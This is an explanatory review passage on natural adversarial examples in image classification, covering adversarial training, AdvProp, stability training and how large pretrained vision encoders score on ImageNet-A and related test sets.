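Suppose an ordinary network relies on a faint pixel pattern that gives the right class for 95% of photographs. An adversarially trained network can't rely on the pattern, because an attacker can reverse it, so it uses the object's outline, which gives the right class for 85%. If the two cues fail independently, the second network correctly classifies 4.25% of photographs that the first gets wrong, and misclassifies 14.25% that the first gets right. Its overall accuracy is ten points lower, but it would score 85% on a test set of only the first network's mistakes.

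If brittle patterns caused most of the errors on ImageNet-A, a network that had stopped using them should score far above 2%. It shouldn't be expected to reach 85%, because real cues overlap and adversarially trained networks are weaker classifiers in general. But the adversarially trained network scored below the ordinary one, which is good evidence that most of these errors have another cause, or at least a second cause that remains when the brittle patterns are gone.

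The evidence comes from a single network, and adversarial training only discourages a network from relying on patterns that a change within the attacker's limit can reverse. The result is also only weak evidence about the geometric account, because adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training photographs but may not move it away from photographs that look very different from them.

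### The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared many network designs under matched training conditions. Training only on images altered by an attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unmodified ImageNet photographs from 76.3% to 57.8%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell from 66.6% to 60.1%.

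A simple way to see where the cost comes from is to split the errors in two, as Mirsadeghi (2026), in *Active machine learning approach to adversarial training improves trade-off between natural accuracy*, does:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of images that a network gets wrong when an attacker may alter them. The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share it gets wrong when they are unaltered. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that it gets right when they are unaltered but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

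The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2%, made up of a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%. Their ordinarily trained network had a natural error of 4.8%, but an attacker can flip nearly all the correct answers of such a network. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the total error, and here it lowered the boundary error by more than 50 points while adding about eight natural errors per hundred images. It is therefore a poor choice for someone who only cares about unmodified photographs.

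Adversarial training may even increase the number of natural adversarial examples in the narrower sense, meaning misclassified images that tiny changes could correct. Tao and colleagues found that such changes could correct all of an ordinary network's errors and 81% of an adversarially trained network's. If the same rates held for Mądry's networks, natural adversarial examples would rise from 4.8% of the test images for the ordinary network to about 10.3% for the adversarially trained one.

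Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is unavoidable. Mirsadeghi cites some who argue that robustness and accuracy are conflicting goals, and others who argue that a network can achieve both with enough training data.

### Mixing crafted and ordinary images

Training on ordinary and attacked images together can avoid much of the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The best-known method is AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. Many convolutional networks rescale the numbers inside each layer using an average and a spread measured on the training images. Attacked images have different statistics from ordinary ones, so a single set of measurements suits neither kind well. AdvProp keeps a separate set for each kind and uses the ordinary-image set to classify new photographs.

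In the results that Li and colleagues collected for EfficientNet-B7, AdvProp raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 6.6 points. No augmentation method improved ResNet-50 by as much, although EfficientNet-B7 started from a much higher score. AdvProp removed about a tenth of the errors on whole photographs and a fifth of those on photographs cropped by hand. This suggests that training on adversarial images mainly helped the network recognise the objects, and did less to stop their surroundings from misleading it.

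Tang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images in each batch, without separate statistics. They tested this on ViT-B/16 and on MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches without convolutions or a transformer's attention. The basic training recipe used little augmentation. The strong recipe, which they tried only on ViT-B/16, included Mixup and other methods.

| Network and recipe | Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
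|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, basic | Ordinary | 66.7 | 3.87 | 18.5 |
| ViT-B/16, basic | Half attacked | 70.0 | 5.04 | 20.7 |
| MLP-Mixer, basic | Ordinary | 62.6 | 2.71 | 17.6 |
| MLP-Mixer, basic | Half attacked | 68.3 | 3.85 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/16, strong | Ordinary | 75.1 | 6.47 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16, strong | Half attacked | 74.7 | 6.57 | 19.5 |

With the basic recipe, training on attacked images improved every score in the table. Tang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is "universally effective" for the robustness of transformers and MLP-Mixers. Their results for the strong recipe don't support this for natural adversarial examples, because training on attacked images added only eight correct answers out of 7,500 on ImageNet-A, and the ImageNet-O score fell.

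The strong recipe alone raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-A accuracy from 3.87% to 6.47%, a larger gain than attacked images gave with the basic recipe. Attacked images may help a poorly trained transformer mainly by adding variety, and so help little when other augmentation already provides it. But their smaller gain with the strong recipe might also be due to a weaker attack, which could change each pixel value by only half a grey level, compared with up to 16 with the basic recipe.

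The same mixture lowered the clean accuracy of convolutional networks. Differences in normalization, the rescaling of a network's internal values, may be part of the reason. Transformers and MLP-Mixers usually compute the statistics for this from each image separately, so attacked images in a batch don't affect how the network processes ordinary ones. Convolutional networks usually share statistics across the batch, so attacked images can affect ordinary ones, which is the problem AdvProp addresses. Tang and colleagues leave the question open.

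### Choosing which images to train on

Mirsadeghi's method tries to improve the trade-off by selecting images during training. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Attack every image in the batch.
2. Measure the margin for each ordinary and each attacked image, which is the gap between the network's two most likely classes.
3. Train only on the images with the smallest margins, and take the same number of ordinary and attacked ones.

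The idea comes from active learning, in which a program selects the examples likely to improve its learning most. Mirsadeghi added this selection step to ordinary adversarial training, MART and TRADES. The table gives average results for two network designs on small-image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy means accuracy against AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 grey levels.

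| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | With selection | Robust accuracy (%) | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.72 | – | 0.40 | – |
| Adversarial training | 53.54 | 56.23 | 24.68 | 26.36 |
| MART | 52.41 | 56.31 | 24.70 | 26.40 |
| TRADES | 50.62 | 55.79 | 23.91 | 24.57 |

Selection raised both kinds of accuracy and narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training by a third to a half. Even so, all three methods remained more than four points less accurate than ordinary training on unmodified images.

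The gain in robustness is less certain. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 26.20% for adversarial training with or without selection, and TRADES did slightly better without it. The networks were also weak. With selection, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 71.76% clean and 35.10% robust accuracy in the setting that gave the highest clean accuracy. Both figures are about 12 points lower than Dong and colleagues report for ordinary adversarial training of the same design at the same attack strength. Averaging may explain some of that difference, but a method that improves a poorly trained network might not help a better one.

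It's also doubtful that the gain comes from concentrating on the hardest images. When Mirsadeghi trained that ResNet-18 on the hardest quarter of each batch, clean accuracy was 62.28%. Training on the hardest three quarters raised it to 71.76%, while robust accuracy fell slightly, from 36.20% to 35.10%. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen images would show how much the selection contributes.

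### Stability training

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily protect against the small changes that cameras and software make to images. Unlike an attacker's worst-case perturbations, these changes aren't chosen to cause errors. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, adversarial training made convolutional networks less robust to ordinary differences in how software decodes and resizes images.

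Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, addressed such changes directly. They give the example of two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a person. A network gave "fox" a probability of 27% in one frame and 63% in the other. Their method adds random noise to each training image $x$ to make a copy $x'$, and minimises

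$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{stability}}(x, x'), \qquad L_{\text{stability}} = -\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\,\log P(y_j \mid x').$$

$L_0$ is the usual loss on the original image, $P(y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much stability counts. The second term penalises the network for giving the copy a different answer. (The paper calls it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the printed formula is the cross-entropy, which also penalises uncertainty. If the network gives two classes 50% each for both the image and its copy, the divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is 0.69.)

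Unlike training on hard positives, the method does not train the network to match the distorted copy to the correct label. Zheng and colleagues had found that adding noisy images to the ordinary training set made a network fit the task badly. In a test of ranking similar images, its score fell from 7,312 to 5,065 with the strongest noise. To save computation, they first trained the network normally, then added the stability term and adjusted only the last layers.

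They tested the method on ImageNet with Inception, a convolutional network, and with versions of the test photographs compressed as JPEG files.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training, accuracy (%) | Stability training, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1 | 75.7 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1 | 67.9 |

Stability training removed about 17% of the errors on the most heavily compressed photographs, even though the network had trained on random noise, not compression. On the original photographs, the gain was only 0.1 points, within the paper's margin of error of 0.3.

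One would expect this from the formula. If a network confidently gives the same wrong answer to a photograph and its noisy copy, the stability term is close to zero and does not correct the error. The method suits errors that appear and disappear with small changes, such as when a network sometimes labelled the pen in the webcam footage "revolver". It is unlikely to help with ImageNet-A, whose photographs the filtering networks misclassified in all ten crops.

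### Whether robust networks categorise images as people do

Adversarial training could do more than make networks resistant to small changes in an image if it taught them to divide images into classes the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether it does, using pictures to which two adversarially trained networks assign different classes with high confidence.

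They made the pictures with BigGAN, a program that generates images after training on ImageNet. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and two different classes $A$ and $B$, they searched for a generated picture $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x).$$

This number is small only if the first classifier gives a high probability to $A$ and the second gives one to $B$. The search didn't use gradients, so hiding a network's gradients would not be enough to protect it.

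The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and two larger networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, all trained to resist changes of up to 4 grey levels. The test used eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Each combination of a pair of classifiers and an ordered pair of classes contributed three pictures, for a total of 1,008. For each picture, ten of the 60 online participants chose between the two classes.

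On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, a classifier's answers matched participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. An individual participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten participants agreed.

The result of about 50% shows that none of the four classifiers matched people's choices much better than the others. It doesn't measure how often they disagree with people in general. The two classifiers in each comparison always give opposite answers, so each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The average over the four therefore has to be about 50%, even if all four agree with people on nearly every other picture. Reznik and colleagues point out that a single classifier could still have scored far above the others if it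 categorised pictures as people do.

Their other comparisons avoid this problem. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on pictures made with the other three. Another 17 adversarially trained networks, not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people looking at the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, networks that resisted attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often.

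Reznik and colleagues explain the gap by noting that adversarial training directly constrains a network's decision boundaries only close to the training photographs. That would also explain why it helped so little on ImageNet-A, whose photographs differ from the training photographs by far more than a few grey levels.

All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether this brought them closer to human judgement than ordinary training would have. Earlier experiments described in the paper suggest that it does to some extent, because people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one about pictures based on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The pictures in the new study are also generated blends of two classes, so the rate of disagreement on them is weak evidence of how often robust networks misclassify real photographs.

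### A comparison that would settle the question

Crafted images have reduced errors on ImageNet-A only when researchers mixed them with ordinary ones in training. The improvement was substantial for a large convolutional network that kept separate normalization statistics for the two kinds of image, and small for transformers and MLP-Mixers trained with a basic recipe. In each case, the crafted images could have helped as general data augmentation, without correcting any weakness that natural and crafted examples share.

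To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to train the same network design on ordinary images alone, on ordinary images mixed with crafted ones, and on ordinary images mixed with images containing equally large random noise. They should repeat the mixtures with and without separate statistics and at several attack strengths, using the same augmentation throughout. They should then compare networks with the same clean accuracy, since a better classifier will usually do better on hard photographs, whatever made it better.

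ImageNet-A alone would be an unfair test, because it contains only images that ordinary networks misclassified. Adding a second set, filtered in the same way with adversarially trained networks, would make the comparison fairer. If adversarial training corrects a particular kind of error, new adversarially trained networks should do well on the first set, and new ordinary networks should do comparatively badly on the second. If the two kinds of network merely make different mistakes, each should do about equally well on the other's set. If both do badly on both sets, the errors probably come from something that adversarial training doesn't change, such as gaps in the photographs that all the networks learned from.

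## Do larger datasets and newer models remove the errors?

Newer networks classify most of ImageNet-A correctly. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 92.6% for its largest network, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50. That is slightly above the figure of about 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for the graduate students who built the set.

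Better networks and more data should remove natural adversarial examples in general if networks failed on these photographs because they were too weak or were trained on too few pictures. But a high score on a fixed set of older networks' mistakes could also mean that newer networks fail on different photographs.

### Early gains from larger networks and extra labels

Hendrycks and colleagues tested three families of convolutional network at three depths. Squeeze-and-Excitation, which they describe as a form of self-attention, adjusts the strength of each filter to suit the image. Res2Net processes features at several scales within each block of layers. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-A.

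| Design | 50 layers | 101 layers | 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2.17 | 4.72 | 6.05 |
| ResNet with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 6.17 | 8.55 | 9.35 |
| Res2Net (v1b) | 14.59 | 21.84 | 22.4 |

Tripling the depth of ResNet helped less than adding Squeeze-and-Excitation to the 50-layer version, and far less than switching to Res2Net. Some of these gains may come from the modified networks being less like the ResNet-50s used to select the photographs.

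Extra labelled data gave mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes. Its accuracy rose to 11.41%. Training first on Places365 instead, a collection of labelled scenes, lowered it to 1.56%. They concluded that better designs were more promising than more data, because ten times as much data had raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points. They tested only a ResNet-50, which may have been too small to benefit fully from the extra images.

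The transformer DeiT, trained only on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, scored 7.25%, 19.1% and 28.2% in its three sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the augmentation explains part of its advantage over convolutional networks, since Mixup alone had raised ResNet-50's score by about four points. Experiments by Tang and colleagues support this. They trained 49 designs with matched settings, and the five best on ImageNet-A were two versions of the transformer Swin and three convolutional networks. Larger versions of a design usually did better, but for some lightweight designs neither more parameters nor more data helped.

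### Pretraining on billions of images

The large gains came from image encoders. These networks turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. Many learn from pictures and captions collected from the web. CLIP, the best-known early example, has one encoder for images and another for text. Training makes the embedding of each picture similar to the embedding of its own caption and different from the embeddings of other captions in the batch.

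Such a network can classify pictures without any further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The text encoder turns each class name into an embedding $t_k$, usually after inserting the name into phrases such as "a photo of a hard to see {class}". If $v$ is the embedding of the picture, the answer is the class with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\|v\|\,\|t_k\|}.$$

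The other common method is a linear probe. Researchers leave the encoder unchanged and train a single layer of weighted sums on its embeddings of labelled ImageNet pictures. This also works for encoders trained on images without text, such as the one in *DINOv3* (2025).

The table compares large encoders on ImageNet-A. The zero-shot scores come from Bolya and colleagues, and the linear-probe scores come from *DINOv3*. Numbers in brackets are input image widths in pixels.

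| Encoder | Main training data | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | Linear probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 5.4 billion captioned images, 22 million captioned videos | 92.6 (448) | 89.0 (448) |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 10 billion captioned images | 90.5 (384) | 84.6 (512) |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2 billion captioned images | 87.3 (224) | 81.6 (448) |
| DINOv3 | Images without captions | – | 86.9 (512) |
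| DINOv2, largest version | 142 million images without captions | – | 81.7 (448) |

Scores rose quickly, but in stages. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) lists zero-shot scores between 73.6% and 82.1% for four earlier CLIP-type networks. Two proprietary networks in Bolya's comparison, CoCa and LiT-22B, had reached about 90% before Perception Encoder did.

For the three encoders with both scores, the linear probe was about four points more accurate than zero-shot classification on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. On ImageNet-A it was 3.6 to 5.9 points less accurate, even though two of the encoders received larger images in the probe tests. This is probably because the probe learns from ImageNet photographs and picks up cues that are reliable there but not on ImageNet-A. That would be shortcut learning in the last layer alone. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two papers may have differed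 in other details of the evaluation.

Larger encoders do much better on ImageNet-A than smaller ones with the same kind of training. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports linear-probe scores of 34.1%, 55.5% and 71.4% for three sizes of DINOv2, from smallest to largest. The largest model made 57% fewer errors than the smallest on the harder ImageNet-A photographs, but only 27% fewer on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

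Model size alone doesn't remove the errors. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a linear-probe score of 10.2% for MAE, a very large transformer trained only on ImageNet to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. DINO, a much smaller transformer trained differently on the same pictures, scored 23.9%. In the *DINOv3* comparison, Web-DINO scored 71.6%, about 15 points below DINOv3, although both models have 7 billion parameters.

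*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) measured the returns from scale more systematically. It fitted the error rate $E$ of CLIP-type networks to the formula

$$E = \beta C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the total computation used in training and $\beta$ is a constant. For a group of ImageNet robustness sets taken together, $\alpha$ was −0.13 for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP that learned from the public LAION collections. It was −0.24 for the original CLIP networks, which learned from a different collection of 400 million images. At these rates, ten times as much computation removes about 26% of OpenCLIP's errors and 42% of CLIP's. Halving the errors takes roughly 200 times as much computation for OpenCLIP but only 18 times as much for CLIP. The choice of training pictures may therefore matter as much as their number. The formula also implies that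 errors keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

### More photographs or better training

Large encoders usually have more data, more parameters and better training methods than the networks they replace, so their scores alone don't show that photographs missing from the training data caused the older networks' errors. An experiment in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* helps separate these causes using distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teachers were DINOv2 networks trained on 142 million images, while the students saw only the 1.2 million in ImageNet.

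| Network size | DINOv2, trained on 142 million images | Student, trained on ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Base | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| Large | 71.4 | 68.7 |

The students came within about three points of DINOv2 on ImageNet-A at every size. The paper suggests the remaining gap may come from a lack of training data. The large student is the best test of this, because the small and base students had smaller teachers than the corresponding DINOv2 networks did.

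DeiT's base version, which also learned from ImageNet pictures but with class labels instead of a teacher, scored 28.2%, compared with 52.4% for the base student. The two differ in other ways, but the 24-point gap suggests that ImageNet is varied enough for a network to learn to recognise many of the hard photographs if it receives more information about each training picture than a single label. A label such as "alligator" doesn't distinguish the animal from the water around it, while a teacher's output can convey much more about what is in the picture.

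This shows that a network can learn to classify unusual photographs without training on such photographs itself, so the poor scores of early networks were not simply due to gaps in their training images. Large datasets may still be necessary, since the teacher needed one.

Bolya and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by changing the training method while keeping the data fixed. They started with a standard CLIP-type network and 2.3 billion captioned images, and kept total computation about the same. They used larger batches, a different optimiser, higher resolution near the end of training, and better ways of encoding position and combining features. These five changes together raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 2.1 points and average accuracy on six test sets, including ImageNet-A, by 5.0 points.

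The higher resolution raised average accuracy by 1.4 points, the largest of these gains. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that many objects in ImageNet-A are too small for a network to recognise at the usual input size. Bolya and colleagues also added heavy random cropping, brightness and saturation changes, and mirror images. They found that augmentation helped even after training on billions of samples.

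Training on captioned videos raised the largest network's score on ImageNet-A from 91.2% to 92.6%, removing about a sixth of its errors. The videos added only 22 million examples to 5.4 billion images, so their content and detailed captions probably mattered more than their number.

### What a score above 90% measures

Perception Encoder scores higher on ImageNet-A's hard photographs than on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where its zero-shot accuracy is 85.4%. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the ordinary test has 1,000 possible answers, many of them very similar, while ImageNet-A has only 200, which are hard to confuse. For example, a network may mislabel an alligator as a crocodile on the ordinary test, but "crocodile" isn't one of the 200 answers on ImageNet-A. A fair comparison would use ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes, on which even older classifiers usually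 score above 90%.

Accuracy can fall substantially when classes are added. On ObjectNet, another set of deliberately difficult photographs, Perception Encoder scored 88.2% on the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet and 79.0% on all 313. Part of that drop may have occurred because the extra classes are harder in themselves.

Wrong labels distort the ordinary test too. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) compared zero-shot accuracy on the original ImageNet validation set and on a version with cleaner labels. Accuracy rose from 77.01% to 87.10% for CLIP and from 83.04% to 91.94% for SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. Cleaning the labels removed about half of the apparent errors. The same paper notes that zero-shot accuracy also depends strongly on the wording of the class names, and that the standard test replaces ImageNet's original names with ones that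 work better.

Another concern is that networks may have trained on the test photographs. The pictures in ImageNet-A came from public websites, and encoders learn from billions of web images, so some overlap is likely. If a share $q$ of the test photographs was in the training data and the network classifies all of those correctly, a total accuracy of $A$ implies an accuracy on the rest of

$$\frac{A-q}{1-q}.$$

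With an overlap of 10%, Perception Encoder's accuracy would drop from 92.6% to 91.8% on the other photographs. With an overlap of 50%, it would still be 85.2%. Memorisation could therefore inflate the score by several points, but it can't plausibly account for most of the rise from 2%.

The distillation experiment is further evidence against memorisation. The students learned only from ImageNet's training pictures, so they could not have memorised the photographs in ImageNet-A directly. If much of the large DINOv2 network's score came from having seen those photographs, its student should have lost far more than 2.7 points.

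Training data can also be tuned to a test without containing the test's images. *SigLIP 2* (2025) points out that the developers of DFN, a competing network, selected its training images with a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet. Bolya and colleagues suspect that Google's private JFT-3B collection is also tuned for ImageNet. A "zero-shot" network has had no extra training for the test, but its developers may still have chosen its training data with ImageNet in mind.

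The problem is much worse for ImageNet-O because its pictures come from ImageNet-22K. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for networks trained on that collection and recommend training only on the 1,000 standard classes. Their ResNet-50 improved from 16.20% to 21.86% with ImageNet-21K pretraining, but its training data included some of the "unknown" pictures. ImageNet-O scores therefore can't show whether large encoders have improved at detecting unfamiliar classes.

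### Telling a network what to look for

A person looking for a dog may find one in a photograph that at first seems meaningless. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2021) tested whether giving a network a class to look for similarly helps with natural adversarial examples. The method adjusts the network's filters to suit a target class chosen before the network receives the image, whereas Squeeze-and-Excitation adjusts them to suit each image.

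They took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet and inserted a layer with 512 weights, one for each filter in the middle of the network. A weight above 1 strengthens a filter's output, a weight below 1 weakens it, and zero turns it off. They trained only these weights, using ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the training loss, each picture of the target class had weight $\alpha$, and each picture of the other 999 classes had weight $(1-\alpha)/999$. At $\alpha = 0.001$ all classes count equally, at 0.5 the target counts as much as all the others combined, and at 1 only the target counts.

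Luo and colleagues trained separate weights for each of the 200 ImageNet-A classes at five values of $\alpha$. They tested each version on equal numbers of ImageNet-A photographs with and without the target class. The network still chose among all 1,000 classes. A hit means the network named the target when it was present, and a false alarm means it named the target when it was absent.

A network could get more hits just by naming the target more often, so they also measured sensitivity,

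$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the geometric formulas. Suppose that a hint raises the hit rate from 5% to 30%. If false alarms rise from 0.1% to 1%, sensitivity increases from 1.45 to 1.80, so the network really has become better at telling the target from other things. If false alarms rise to 3%, sensitivity falls to 1.36, and the extra hits come from a greater readiness to name the target.

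In the experiment, stronger attention to the target raised both hits and false alarms. Sensitivity was significantly higher at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at the other settings. The best setting depends on the scoring rule, though. In their 2020 preprint with the same title, an answer counted if it was among the network's five best guesses, and sensitivity on the same kind of photographs was highest at $\alpha = 0.999$.

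The improvement shows that the unchanged filters already detected useful information about some of the misclassified objects, but that the network had weighted it badly. Luo and colleagues also retrained the network's whole last layer, about four million weights, for each target, but this worked less well than adjusting the 512 filter weights. They suggest that the last layer is too late to change how the network represents the picture.

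A hint helps when someone is searching for a particular thing, but it doesn't fix the errors in general. To label an unknown photograph, a program would have to try each class as the target. With 200 classes and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it would raise about two false alarms on a typical photograph and often miss the correct class.

NaturalBench (2024), a collection of natural adversarial examples for models that answer questions about images, guards against this kind of bias by pairing each question with two photographs that have different correct answers. A model that always answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions therefore gets one of each pair wrong. Each pair of photographs comes with two such questions, so random guessing gets all four answers right only one time in 16.

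### Old errors and new ones

Newer networks no longer make most of the mistakes that Hendrycks and colleagues collected, and they also make fewer mistakes on photographs nobody selected for difficulty. On the cleaner ImageNet labels, the error rate fell from 12.9% for CLIP to 8.1% for SigLIP. Natural adversarial examples have therefore become rarer, at least among pictures like those in ImageNet.

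Larger datasets and newer models have not removed the errors, and gains on ImageNet-A are larger than gains elsewhere. From the smallest to the largest version of Perception Encoder, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 92.6% on ImageNet-A, but only from 52.1% to 62.3% on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes around the world. Some of the remaining errors on Dollar Street may be due to ambiguous categories, so not all of them are natural adversarial examples. Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard by filtering with CLIP, which showed that a newer network can still be used to find difficult images.

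ImageNet-A can't measure how often newer networks misclassify photographs that the old ResNet-50s classified correctly, because it leaves out all of those photographs. Suppose that an old network misclassifies 2,000 of 10,000 new photographs, and a modern one misclassifies 300, including 150 that the old network also got wrong. The modern network would score 92.5% on a test set made from the old network's mistakes. That test set would leave out the modern network's other 150 errors, which are half of its total.

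A better test would start with a random sample of carefully labelled photographs taken after developers had collected the networks' training data. Researchers would run an old ResNet-50 and several modern encoders on every photograph. Comparing their error counts would show whether errors are becoming rarer, and counting the photographs that only the modern encoders misclassify would show whether new errors are replacing old ones. Researchers could then build a hard set from one modern encoder's mistakes and test the others on it. If encoders with different designs and training data also failed on most of those photographs, they would share a weakness that larger datasets and newer models had not removed.
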